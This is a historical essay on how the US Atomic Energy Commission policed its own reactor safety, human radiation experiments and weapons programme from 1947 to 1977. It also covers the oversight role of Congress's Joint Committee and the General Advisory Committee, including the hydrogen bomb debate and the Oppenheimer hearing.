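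## The AEC as its own safety regulator, 1947 to 1975

The engineers who tried to make bombs safer worked for a different agency from the crews who handled them, but reactors, factories and medical research had no such separation. The AEC owned the plants, wrote the safety rules and judged whether it had followed them. From 1954 it also licensed private companies to run nuclear power plants, while trying to persuade more companies to build them.

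Until 1954 the government owned every reactor, so reactor safety was its responsibility alone. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress let companies own reactors and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes this change and is fairly sympathetic to the AEC. Mazuzan and Walker wrote it as historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's safety work.

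Some members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had considered assigning development and regulation to separate agencies. But the two agencies would have competed for the few people who understood reactors. They might also have worked at cross-purposes while the technology was so young. The staffing argument was good in 1954, because a regulator without reactor engineers would have had to take the AEC's word for nearly everything.

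The risk was that the people in charge would treat safety rules mainly as an obstacle. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". That April the AEC set up its first full-time staff to evaluate reactor hazards, and put it under Alfonso Tammaro, who ran research and industrial development. Tammaro said he needed the extra responsibility "like I need a hole in the head". Within months the staff moved to a new Division of Civilian Application, which both licensed private reactors and promoted civilian uses of atomic energy.

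### The Reactor Safeguard Committee and the seventeen-mile rule

The AEC did get outside advice on safety early on. In June 1947 it created the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a group of leading scientists under the physicist Edward Teller. Some of Teller's friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

The committee asked the designers of each reactor to describe the worst accident they could imagine and to show that their safety devices would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of something worse, and if they found a plausible accident that the designers had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. The first engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should be based on experience, and that nobody had enough experience with reactors to write them. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. Teller answered that an industry could learn from crashes that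 killed ten or even 150 people, but a reactor accident might endanger a whole city.

The committee could only advise. The commissioners did not ask it to weigh safety against the needs of the wider programme, because they thought that decision was theirs alone.

By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for how much empty land a reactor needed:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius of the exclusion area in miles, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The rule assumed the worst possible accident, with no containment building and half of the radioactive fission products escaping in a cloud. It also allowed for the weather and evacuation time. A person at the edge of the area would still receive 300 roentgens, a dose that can kill. The committee wanted a second zone beyond the edge where people could live, but with no large town or important industry.

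For a 10-megawatt reactor, P is 10,000 kilowatts and its square root is 100, so the radius is one mile. A large power station produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat to make 1,000 megawatts of electricity. P is then 3,000,000 kilowatts and its square root is about 1,732, so the radius is about 17.3 miles.

| Thermal power | Exclusion radius | Area inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 megawatts | 0.55 miles | 0.9 square miles |
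| 10 megawatts | 1 mile | 3 square miles |
| 100 megawatts | 3.2 miles | 31 square miles |
| 3,000 megawatts | 17.3 miles | 942 square miles |

The area is proportional to the power, at about a third of a square mile per megawatt of heat. The government could find 942 square miles in the Idaho desert, but a power company could not buy that much land near a city. It wanted its plants close to its customers because transmission lines were expensive.

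Engineers found a way around the rule at West Milton, New York, where General Electric was building a test version of a submarine reactor 25 to 30 miles from Albany, Schenectady and Troy. They enclosed the reactor in a large steel shell to hold in whatever escaped from it. Nearly every American power reactor designed after that had some form of containment. According to an early siting paper in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files, the reason was that adequate exclusion distances were not feasible. The paper also says that such safety features were not strictly equivalent to distance. A steel shell protects people only if it survives the accident, while seventeen miles of empty land gives some protection however the reactor fails.

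The AEC had trouble deciding how much closer to people a reactor could be built if it had a containment shell. In 1958 the committee, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed a small reactor planned for Elk River, Minnesota. In the applicant's worst case, someone who stayed at the site boundary for eight hours would receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid. Clifford Beck, who ran the AEC's hazards staff, said later that year that any dose over 200 rems would concern him. The committee approved the site, with conditions on the containment and on buying more land, and admitted that it had relaxed its earlier practice.

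In 1959 Beck and Harold Price, the AEC's chief regulator, published draft siting guidelines. They suggested a distance of at least a quarter of a mile for reactors below 100 megawatts and up to three-quarters of a mile for larger ones. The old rule would have required up to three miles for the smaller reactors. The industry objected even to the shorter distances, partly because the public might come to regard them as fixed, and the AEC withdrew the draft. It did not adopt a siting rule until 1962, when it issued an interim one.

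To some extent, the regulator was giving way to the companies it was supposed to police. But the technical problem was also hard. Almost every reactor had a different design, few had run for long, and the committee's members disagreed about whether they could quantify the risk at all.

The AEC's conflict of interest was plainer over fallout from bomb tests, which reached many more people than any reactor did. The AEC ran the tests and also told the public how dangerous they were. It paid for important research on fallout and published a great deal of it, as even its critics conceded. But Mazuzan and Walker find that it consistently chose the most reassuring interpretation and left its critics to announce the worrying possibilities. The commissioners thought that falling behind the Soviet Union was more dangerous than fallout, and a military department would very likely have thought the same.

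### Plutonium, patients and consent

The new agency also inherited the secret that Manhattan Project doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. The doctors did not expect the patients to benefit. The results later became the basis for safety procedures for plutonium workers.

In 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which reported the following year. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* reconstructs what the civilians did when they found out. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the Manhattan District's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because he thought it contained nothing that the secrecy guidelines protected. The AEC soon overruled him. On 28 February 1947 one of its declassification officers warned that the report could expose the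 government to "a devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity. The officer thought the doctors had probably obtained consent, but the report did not mention any.

In July the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, asked again, adding that the laboratory's medical and biological directors thought release would not harm the national interest. The AEC still refused, because the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

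That same year the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote two letters setting strict rules for experiments on patients. The April letter required some expectation that the research might help the patient, and two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood the explanation and was willing. In November Wilson asked for the patient's own "informed consent in writing".

ACHRE thinks the AEC's new ethical rules gave it another reason to keep the earlier experiments secret. The AEC would release reports only on experiments that met Wilson's terms, and none of the 17 plutonium injections carried out before the letters met them. Scientists wrote a fuller report on the injections in 1950, but the public could not get it until 1971.

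The rules also seem to have had little effect on later research. ACHRE's *Findings 1-7* reports evidence that doctors followed the April requirement in at least one case, but no evidence that the AEC put the rules into its research contracts or routinely told researchers about them. Staff at the AEC's own laboratories kept writing to ask what the policy was.

The AEC was better at controlling physical risk. Any hospital or university that wanted to use radioactive isotopes in people had to set up a committee of at least three qualified doctors or researchers to review each proposal, and an AEC subcommittee then reviewed it again. These committees checked the dose but did not enforce consent. The Army had started a similar system in 1946, and according to the Department of Energy's archive on the experiments, the AEC reissued the Manhattan Project's application forms with little revision.

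Most of the experiments probably did no physical harm. ACHRE counted about 4,000 between 1944 and 1974, most of which used small tracer doses similar to those in research today. The exceptions included studies that gave radioactive iodine to children. ACHRE estimated that these studies exposed about 500 people to more than minimal risk and would cause 1.3 additional cases of thyroid cancer in the whole group. The patients in the plutonium study were wronged mainly because doctors used them as subjects without properly informing them, and the government then concealed it.

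Civilian control does not seem to have protected research subjects much better than Army control would have. The Army issued a regulation on volunteers for medical research in the 1920s, and the Navy required "informed volunteers" in 1932. The AEC adopted a consent policy for healthy subjects in 1956, three years after the Defense Department, whose policy was top secret. ACHRE found that government agencies in general, military and civilian, failed to put their consent rules into effect. The AEC could also classify the evidence of its own liability, and no outsider was in a position to object.

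### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the head of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, near Detroit. They named it after Enrico Fermi and planned it as a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Liquid sodium would cool it.

The AEC's small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho had just had an accident. A reactor is easier to control if the chain reaction slows down as the core gets hotter, but under some conditions the reaction in this one sped up. On 29 November 1955 scientists were studying this behaviour, knowing that they might melt the core. When the power rose, the operator misunderstood a signal and started a slow shutdown instead of a fast one. The chief scientist noticed and used the fast shutdown control. The incident took two seconds, and part of the core melted. Later analysis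 attributed the accident to fuel rods that had bowed in the heat.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed Cisler's plan in June 1956. It told the AEC there was not enough information to be sure that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. It doubted that the company could get the information in time unless the AEC did much more research. Some members wanted a prototype built at a remote site first, whatever the research found. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on breeders, was more optimistic than most members, but he wrote that a new technology always brings surprises, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that the main purpose of a prototype was to reduce them.

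Lewis Strauss, who now chaired the AEC, told a House subcommittee on 28 June that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking ceremony, while his staff were still considering whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisers' conclusions to the same subcommittee. The AEC then refused to give the advisers' letter to the governor of Michigan. It sent the letter to the Joint Committee with a request to keep it confidential, but Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, sent it back.

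On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue a conditional construction permit. Harold Vance, who voted for it, acknowledged that they would not ordinarily issue a permit until they were satisfied about safety. But he thought that the chances of solving the problems were very good and that waiting might delay an important programme. Murray, who voted against the permit, asked for the press release to mention the split, but the others refused.

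The AEC had a respectable argument. An unfuelled reactor cannot melt down, and the company would need a separate licence before operating this one. The company could try to solve the safety problems during construction, at its own financial risk. Three trade unions, including the United Automobile Workers, replied that once a company had spent millions on a reactor, the AEC would find it very hard to refuse the second licence. The unions also had political motives, though their argument did not depend on them. They disliked the advantage that the programme gave to private utilities, and Anderson had encouraged the auto workers to intervene.

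The AEC heard the unions' challenge to its own decision and upheld the permit in May 1959. An appeals court ruled the permit illegal in June 1960. A year later the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, seven to two. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, agreed with the unions that by the time the AEC made its final safety finding, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

The Supreme Court decided only that the two-step procedure was legal and left it to the AEC to judge whether the reactor was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, wrote to Anderson that Congress had given the courts no power to second-guess the AEC on safety, so the AEC could make mistakes "which no one else can correct". Cox still thought the AEC was less likely than a court to misjudge a reactor, and he was probably right. That is a reason to let experts decide, but they could have worked outside the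 agency that was promoting the reactor.

The AEC later let the plant operate. In October 1966 the plant had the kind of surprise Brooks had expected, when a piece of metal came loose inside the reactor, blocked the flow of sodium and caused some of the fuel to melt. Nobody was hurt.

### SL-1

While the Fermi case was before the Supreme Court, a reactor on the AEC's testing site in Idaho killed three men. The reactor, SL-1, was a small experimental plant for the Army, which wanted reactors to power remote bases. Argonne had handed it over to a company, Combustion Engineering, which operated it under a contract with the AEC, with servicemen working the shifts.

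On 3 January 1961, three of these servicemen were reassembling the drives for the reactor's control rods while it was shut down. Control rods absorb neutrons and so hold back the chain reaction. The central rod apparently rose about 20 inches, almost as fast as a person could lift it. In this design, raising that one rod was enough to start the reaction. The power surged and caused an explosion that killed all three men. Investigators never found out why the rod moved, but it may have stuck and then come free while someone was pulling hard.

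The reactor had been deteriorating for some time. Its control rods often stuck. Its boron strips, which also absorb neutrons, were bowing and wasting away, leaving less margin against an accidental chain reaction when the reactor was shut down. Reviewers of the boron loss had recommended ending the regular fuel inspections and continuing to operate the reactor.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the report of its investigation board, sets out who was supposed to be watching.

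| Body | Duty at SL-1 |
|---|---|
| Military crew | Ran routine shifts, with limited training in reactor physics |
| Combustion Engineering | Immediate responsibility for all operations |
| AEC's Idaho office | Supervised the company |
| AEC's reactor development division | Appraised the Idaho office |
| AEC's inspection division | Checked that the others were making appraisals |
| AEC's licensing division and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Reviewed the original design, with no assigned duty after that |

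The last row is the most telling, because the AEC's safety reviewers had no continuing responsibility for a reactor on the AEC's own site. The Idaho office had to consult the licensing division only about significant changes, and the office itself decided which changes were significant. In late 1960 it rejected a proposal to raise the reactor's power from 3 megawatts to 8.5, but it allowed an increase to 4.7 megawatts, a rise of more than half, which it considered insignificant.

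The board absolved the military crew as a group. It found that people in the company and in the AEC's operating arm had known about all the defects. It also suspected that splitting the work between the crew and the company had made both "less effective than a single organization would have been". The report was candid, considering that the AEC's general manager had appointed the board and that Beck, the head of the hazards staff, was a member. The AEC's first public explanation was narrower. At a June 1961 hearing, Commissioner Robert Wilson blamed the contractor for letting unqualified people make operating decisions, although he also proposed independent groups to appraise every reactor.

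Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024) describes complaints from workers at the site. A local union wrote to one of Idaho's senators that the site lacked disaster teams on each shift, an adequate dispensary and instruments that could read high levels of radiation. Twenty-two people who responded to the alarm received between 3 and 27 roentgens. The AEC admitted that its emergency plans had been weak. It then tightened its procedures so much that some reactors at the site did not restart for two years. One supervisor recalled instructions growing from two pages into thick books.

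SL-1 had no containment building. According to another chapter of the same history, Idaho National Laboratory (2024), the AEC had considered one unnecessary at the remote desert site. The Army had chosen containment for a similar reactor near Washington, D.C., where Alco Products' *Hazards Summary Report for the Army Package Power Reactor* (1955) called it extremely important because of the location. The AEC's film about the SL-1 accident, *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report*, covers the release of about 80 curies of radioactive iodine, which the AEC did not regard as significant in such a remote place.

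Both sides in the Fermi dispute cited the SL-1 accident. Walter Reuther, the president of the auto workers' union, said it would have exposed thousands of people if it had happened near a city. His opponents answered that most of the radioactivity had stayed inside an ordinary building. Neither argument is very strong, because SL-1 was tiny and had a different design from the Fermi reactor.

The accident is also weak evidence against military control. The Army wanted the reactor and servicemen were at the controls, but a company and a civilian agency had kept it running in poor condition.

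### Rickover's two jobs

The Navy avoided this division of responsibility by giving both parts to one man. Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who led the development of the nuclear submarine, kept his rank while also heading an office at the AEC, as POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 2* describes. He was responsible for putting reactors into ships in his Navy post, and for developing those reactors and making sure they were safe in his AEC post.

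When the Navy needed the AEC's agreement on a reactor, Rickover could make the request in one job and answer it in the other. An admiral could not simply order Rickover to keep a doubtful reactor running, because Rickover acted for a civilian agency on safety. The AEC's staff could not easily treat him as an outside customer. He also selected and trained the officers who would run the reactors, so he was responsible for a plant from its design to its daily operation. His dual role combined promotion and regulation even more completely than the AEC did elsewhere.

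The results were very good. The Navy has operated reactors at sea since 1955 and has never reported a meltdown or a death from a reactor accident. It lost two nuclear submarines with everyone aboard, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968. Investigators did not attribute either loss to a reactor accident, but *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down automatically when the crew needed its power to surface.

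Rickover's double post is only one possible explanation for this record. The Navy built test versions of its early reactors on land, which some of the AEC's advisers wanted for the Fermi design. It tried sodium cooling in one submarine, had trouble with leaks and went back to water. After that it stayed with one basic type of reactor and learned from each ship. Naval reactors were much smaller than those in large power stations, and they did not have to produce electricity as cheaply as coal. The crews were carefully chosen. Rickover was unusually demanding, and he stayed in charge until 1982. The Navy also keeps many of the details secret, so outsiders can check less than they can at a commercial plant.

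The AEC and the Air Force set up the same arrangement for a nuclear-powered bomber, which provides a rough test of how much the double post contributed. That programme never produced an aircraft that flew on nuclear power, and one of its test reactors in Idaho had an accidental power surge in 1958. The comparison is not fair, because a bomber was a much harder project than a submarine, but it suggests that the double post was not enough by itself.

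The biggest help was probably that one technically competent office had clear responsibility for the whole job, which nobody had at SL-1. The weakness of the arrangement was that it depended heavily on Rickover. If he had been careless or had put the Navy's schedules first, few people could have overruled him.

### The split of 1974

In August 1956, as soon as the AEC issued the Fermi permit, Anderson had raised the idea of dividing the agency. Chet Holifield, a California congressman on the Joint Committee, wanted safety decisions "divorced from any promotional objectives". The AEC instead tried to separate regulation from promotion internally. It began holding separate meetings on regulation and had a director of regulation by 1961, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both functions.

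The case for keeping the functions together weakened as the industry grew. In 1954 there were no commercial plants to regulate. Twenty years later, the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill to break up the AEC, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), included operating statistics for 27 plants. There were also many more nuclear engineers, so a separate regulator could hope to find competent staff.

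On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that abolished the AEC and divided its work between two new agencies (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and production, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and regulation. Both agencies began work on 19 January 1975.

Congress gave two main reasons for splitting up the AEC. The first was energy policy. After the oil embargo of 1973, Congress wanted one agency to develop every source of energy, and the AEC's laboratories were the obvious place to start. The title of U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) reflects this aim in the phrase "more efficient management". The second reason was the conflict between promotion and safety. The law's opening section declared it in the public interest to separate licensing and regulation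 from the AEC's other functions, and to give each side enough technical resources to do its job. The provision for resources addressed the worry about a shortage of experts, which had kept the functions together in 1954.

The original proposal named the new regulator the Nuclear Energy Commission, which could have been the name of another agency that promoted nuclear power. The Senate committee preferred Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission, and Congress settled on Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

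The separation applied mainly to commercial power plants and other private users of nuclear material. The weapons laboratories, the bomb factories and Rickover's programme went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which mostly continued to regulate its own safety.

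## Congress and scientific advisers as overseers, 1947 to 1977

Two bodies outside the AEC's staff kept watch on it: the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which acted for Congress, and the General Advisory Committee, which gave the commissioners scientific advice.

Congress had much less control over the Manhattan Project. During the war, the government hid the project's money in the budgets of several agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of the Joint Committee, four men approved the funding requests: the chairmen of the Appropriations and Military Affairs committees in each house. They knew some of the project's secrets but had no legal right to any. One of the four, May, later introduced the War Department's bill.

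From 1946 the law required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee's 18 members "fully and currently informed", but for the first few years they received little information. Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican who became chairman in 1947, was mostly concerned with security. Hewlett and Duncan describe a staff under two former intelligence officers and a first report focused on guards, visitors, documents and the kind of people the AEC employed. The committee did not have the figures for the bomb stockpile, and as late as September 1949 its staff director, William Borden, was still asking for them and guessing at the basis of the production goals.

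The House Appropriations Committee also had to approve the AEC's money, and secrecy made this hard to do well. The committee could let a request for millions of dollars for production plants pass unchallenged, yet spend hours on a small sum for roads in one of the AEC's towns. In 1948 Richard Wigglesworth, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, asked the AEC to rank its projects by priority. Lilienthal refused, saying that any of them might be critical to national security. The House cut the budget anyway, and the Senate restored it.

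### How the Joint Committee became so strong

Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who published the standard study of the Joint Committee in the 1960s, describe it as fairly passive until late 1949. In their account, it then gained power steadily, partly through new laws and partly because its members insisted on using existing ones. Power Magazine differs on the timing, saying that the committee quickly became the "political sun" around which the other atomic institutions revolved.

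The Joint Committee's biggest advantage was that it worked for both houses at once. A bill on atomic energy went to the same 18 members whether it started in the House or the Senate, and they held one set of hearings and sent identical reports to both houses. If the houses then passed different versions, members of the Joint Committee also sat on the conference committee that reconciled them. Only four of the AEC's annual authorization bills between 1958 and 1977 needed a conference. The Congressional Research Service knows of no other permanent joint committee in modern times that could write legislation.

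The committee could also step in before the AEC acted. From 1951, the AEC had to submit any plan to share secret data with another country to the committee 30 days in advance, and Congress could block the plan during that time. Congress later applied similar rules to some contracts and to decisions about what to classify. Congress usually only had to threaten a veto, and the Supreme Court struck down vetoes of this kind in 1983. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department, like the AEC, to keep the committee informed about its atomic work. The committee had about 20 staff, while committees were usually limited to four professionals and six clerks.

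Other members of Congress could hardly challenge the Joint Committee because they lacked its information. Senator Stuart Symington, who as secretary of the Air Force had argued for military custody in 1948, served 18 years on the Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. He was also shocked by how much influence Rickover had there.

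Green and Rosenthal thought the committee's most unusual feature was its "positive sense of mission". Its members believed in atomic energy and more often criticised the AEC for doing too little than for doing too much. They protected Rickover's first nuclear submarine from opponents in the Navy. From 1955 they pressed for faster work on civilian power reactors, and in 1956 two of them, Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, proposed a bill to make the AEC build several itself. The Senate passed it, but the House rejected it.

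The committee sometimes served as a safety check, as in the Fermi reactor dispute and after its 1960 tour of bases in Europe. But it also helped make the policies it was supposed to judge. Craig Hosmer, a California congressman on the committee, complained in 1960 that its members and the commissioners had only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of who decided what.

### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

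The committee became much more assertive after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. McMahon, who was chairman again, wanted a bigger response than the faster production Lilienthal proposed. So did Strauss, then one of the five commissioners, who sent the others a memorandum on 5 October calling for a "quantum jump" in weapons.

Strauss had in mind the hydrogen bomb, which scientists called the Super. It would use an ordinary atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its atoms fused. It would probably also need tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. The AEC would have to make the tritium in reactors. Teller had been interested in the idea for years, and Ernest Lawrence came to Washington to promote it. Truman seems to have known nothing about the Super until a White House aide, prompted by Strauss, told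 him that October.

Besides the physics, the commissioners asked the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether the United States would use such a weapon if it had one, and what its military value would be compared with ordinary atomic bombs. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden and had written to Oppenheimer that he would need to hear good arguments before he could recommend against the Super.

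The General Advisory Committee (1949) answered on 30 October. It began by asking for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, a new reactor to supply neutrons, and studies of how to produce more bomb material. But all eight members opposed an all-out effort on the Super.

Some of their reasons were technical. Only a full test could show whether the fusion reaction would start. Even so, they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years.

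They were more worried about what would happen if it worked. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make a bigger explosion, so there was no upper limit except what a plane or ship could carry. The committee considered bombs with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing ones and 20 to 100 times the area of damage. The second range is smaller because the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its energy:

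Area ∝ energy^(2/3)

A hundredfold increase in energy therefore gives about 22 times the area, and a thousandfold increase gives 100 times. Such a bomb could still devastate hundreds of square miles, and the members thought that nobody could use it only against military targets.

Six of the advisers, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that building one would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate with its existing atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

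Fermi and Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because the United States would very probably detect a test.

### The commissioners, Congress and the Joint Chiefs

The commissioners could not agree, and they conceded in their 9 November report to Truman (reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*) that the problem could not be "finally resolved within the Commission". Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against developing the Super at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control and, if that failed, to develop the weapon with the Defense Department's approval.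 Each commissioner could add a separate statement, and by the end of November Strauss was recommending development at the highest priority.

McMahon had already told Teller that the advisers' report made him sick. On 21 November he sent Truman a 5,000-word letter opposing the report. He saw "no moral dividing line" between one big explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. This was a good reply to advisers who were relying on a large stock of atomic bombs for reprisals, but it did not really answer their worry about a weapon with no upper limit on its explosive power.

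The Joint Chiefs were less eager for the Super than McMahon, though they told the secretary of defense, Louis Johnson, that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have it. Their chairman, General Omar Bradley, had told the General Advisory Committee that the weapon's main advantage would be psychological. In January the Joint Chiefs said they saw no need for a crash programme and wanted to determine first whether the weapon was feasible.

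Truman gave the question to a special committee of Johnson, Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. Its staff had trouble establishing what the Super was for. Paul Fine, of the AEC's weapons division, estimated that unless the new bombs were very large, they would damage little more area than the atomic bombs the AEC could make with the same materials and plants. The AEC's representatives complained that the military had full access to their technical information but gave them almost no military estimates in return. When the Joint Chiefs criticized the General Advisory Committee's views in writing, Truman treated the document as confidential advice, so Lilienthal could not send it to the scientists for a reply.

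Meanwhile, the debate had leaked. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned the Super on television while complaining about scientists who leaked secrets. The Washington Post reported his remark in the middle of the month, and Truman told McMahon and the attorney general to stop the leaks. By 17 January the story was on the front page of The New York Times.

The Joint Committee heard from Bradley and the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee on 20 January, and almost agreed on a recommendation that day. McMahon held back because only the military side had testified. When the commissioners appeared a week later, those who had voted against the Super would not say they still opposed it.

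On 31 January the special committee recommended going ahead. An earlier draft would have delayed any decision on production until tests showed that the bomb worked, but Louis Johnson had the clause removed. Lilienthal accepted the recommendation but told the others that there should first be "a real inquiry" into the country's reliance on weapons of mass destruction. The three men then met with Truman for less than ten minutes. Truman said that a quiet examination might have been possible without Senator Johnson's remark, but that he now had no choice. He announced the decision that afternoon, when the Joint Committee was due to finish its own recommendation.

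### What the civilian structure added

Opponents of the Super could make their case through formal channels. Eight eminent scientists and three of the five commissioners running the weapons programme put their objections in writing, and these reached the president. Lilienthal told Acheson that if the commissioners had supported the Super in November, nobody would have considered the larger questions. He was probably right, since Strauss, McMahon and the Joint Chiefs would then all have been on the same side.

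They also gained a three-month delay between the advisers' report and the decision. Smyth thought that the government had come to understand the problem better during the delay and that the work at Los Alamos had not suffered much.

The AEC could not make the military explain why it needed the hydrogen bomb. Two days after Truman's decision, Pike asked whether the armed forces had established a requirement for it. The chairman of the Military Liaison Committee said they had not yet. Much of the pressure to build the bomb had also come from civilians. McMahon, whose name was on the law that created civilian control, wanted it more urgently than the general who chaired the Joint Chiefs did.

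Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the General Advisory Committee had been basically correct. The committee did well on the technical questions. The design it had considered did not work, and progress depended on new ideas at Los Alamos in early 1951. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, within the five years the committee had estimated. The same month it tested an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons, which supports the committee's view that the country could have retaliated without a hydrogen bomb. But the committee had doubted that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, and the Soviets tested one in 1955. Soviet scientists were already working on one before Truman decided, so American restraint alone would probably not have stopped them.

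Hewlett and Duncan criticise the advisers and some of the commissioners for going beyond technical matters, which exposed them to political attack. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) similarly concludes from the atomic debates of 1943 to 1951 that technical experts can be very important but need political skill. This is sensible advice, but a little hard on the General Advisory Committee, because the commissioners had asked it whether the country would use the bomb, a question with no purely technical answer.

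### A civilian agency's arsenal

The hydrogen bomb was part of a much larger build-up. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives the number of weapons and their total explosive power. The last column divides total power by the number of weapons to give the average per weapon.

| Year | Weapons | Total power, in megatons | Average per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 20 kilotons |
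| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 32 kilotons |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,100 kilotons |

The AEC built 7,178 weapons in 1960, nearly 20 a day. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the NNSA, the agency that now maintains it.

Civilian management evidently did not keep the arsenal small. The AEC ran the factories but had little say in how many bombs they should make. In 1949 Louis Johnson refused to let it help decide, arguing that the AEC was the "producer" of the weapons and the military was the "consumer". Truman approved a large expansion of the plants that October, before the government had decided whether to develop the Super.

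The AEC's overseers did not slow the build-up either. McMahon argued that the country could never have enough atomic bombs, and even the advisers who opposed the Super were dissatisfied with the rate of production. A military department might have built more bombs, but probably not many more, because the AEC was already meeting the military's requirements.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained an AEC consultant with access to secrets. In November 1953 Borden, who had left the Joint Committee's staff earlier that year, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access, and the AEC suspended his clearance in December.

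By then Strauss was chairman of the AEC, and its general manager was Kenneth Nichols, the former general who had argued for military custody in 1948. Most of the charges in Nichols's letter to Oppenheimer concerned his communist friends, relatives and causes from before and during the war. Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman had decided to develop it.

A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The AEC's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passing reports to Strauss. The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but it voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing".

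On 29 June, the day before Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire, the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one. The majority cited his associations and defects of character, including lies he had told security officers during the war, and said they were not judging his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Smyth, the only one left of the three commissioners who had opposed developing that bomb, dissented.

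Officially, the AEC did not punish Oppenheimer for his advice. But in 1947 its commissioners, including Strauss, had reviewed most of the same history and cleared him. The biggest change since then was the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb and other weapons, and the AEC probably would not have held a hearing without it. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision against him because the process had been unfair.

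The Army had treated Oppenheimer better. In 1943 its security officers did not want to clear him, but Groves overruled them because the project needed him, not to reward dissent. In 1954 Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the AEC's rules. Those rules followed from the background checks required by the Atomic Energy Act, which gave scientists a formal role as advisers but also gave the AEC a way to remove one.

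The hearing alarmed many scientists, but its effect on later advice is hard to measure. On 29 May 1954, two days after the board's ruling, the General Advisory Committee (1954) told Strauss that weapons tests were among the most important parts of the programme. The committee was repeating an earlier opinion, and its chairman, Rabi, had testified strongly for Oppenheimer, so this advice may not be a sign of timidity.

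### What outsiders could not check

Most of the AEC's critics outside the government had never had a security clearance, which was a harder problem than losing one. In 1949 both the General Advisory Committee and the commissioners wanted the public to know something about the Super. The advisers thought the government could explain the weapon's scale and purpose without revealing how to ignite it. Instead, the public had about two weeks between the first front-page story and Truman's decision.

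Secrecy had kept discussions of the hydrogen bomb from American voters more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Two days after the decision, the commissioners learned that Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, was a Soviet spy. He had taken part in the laboratory's early discussions of the bomb.

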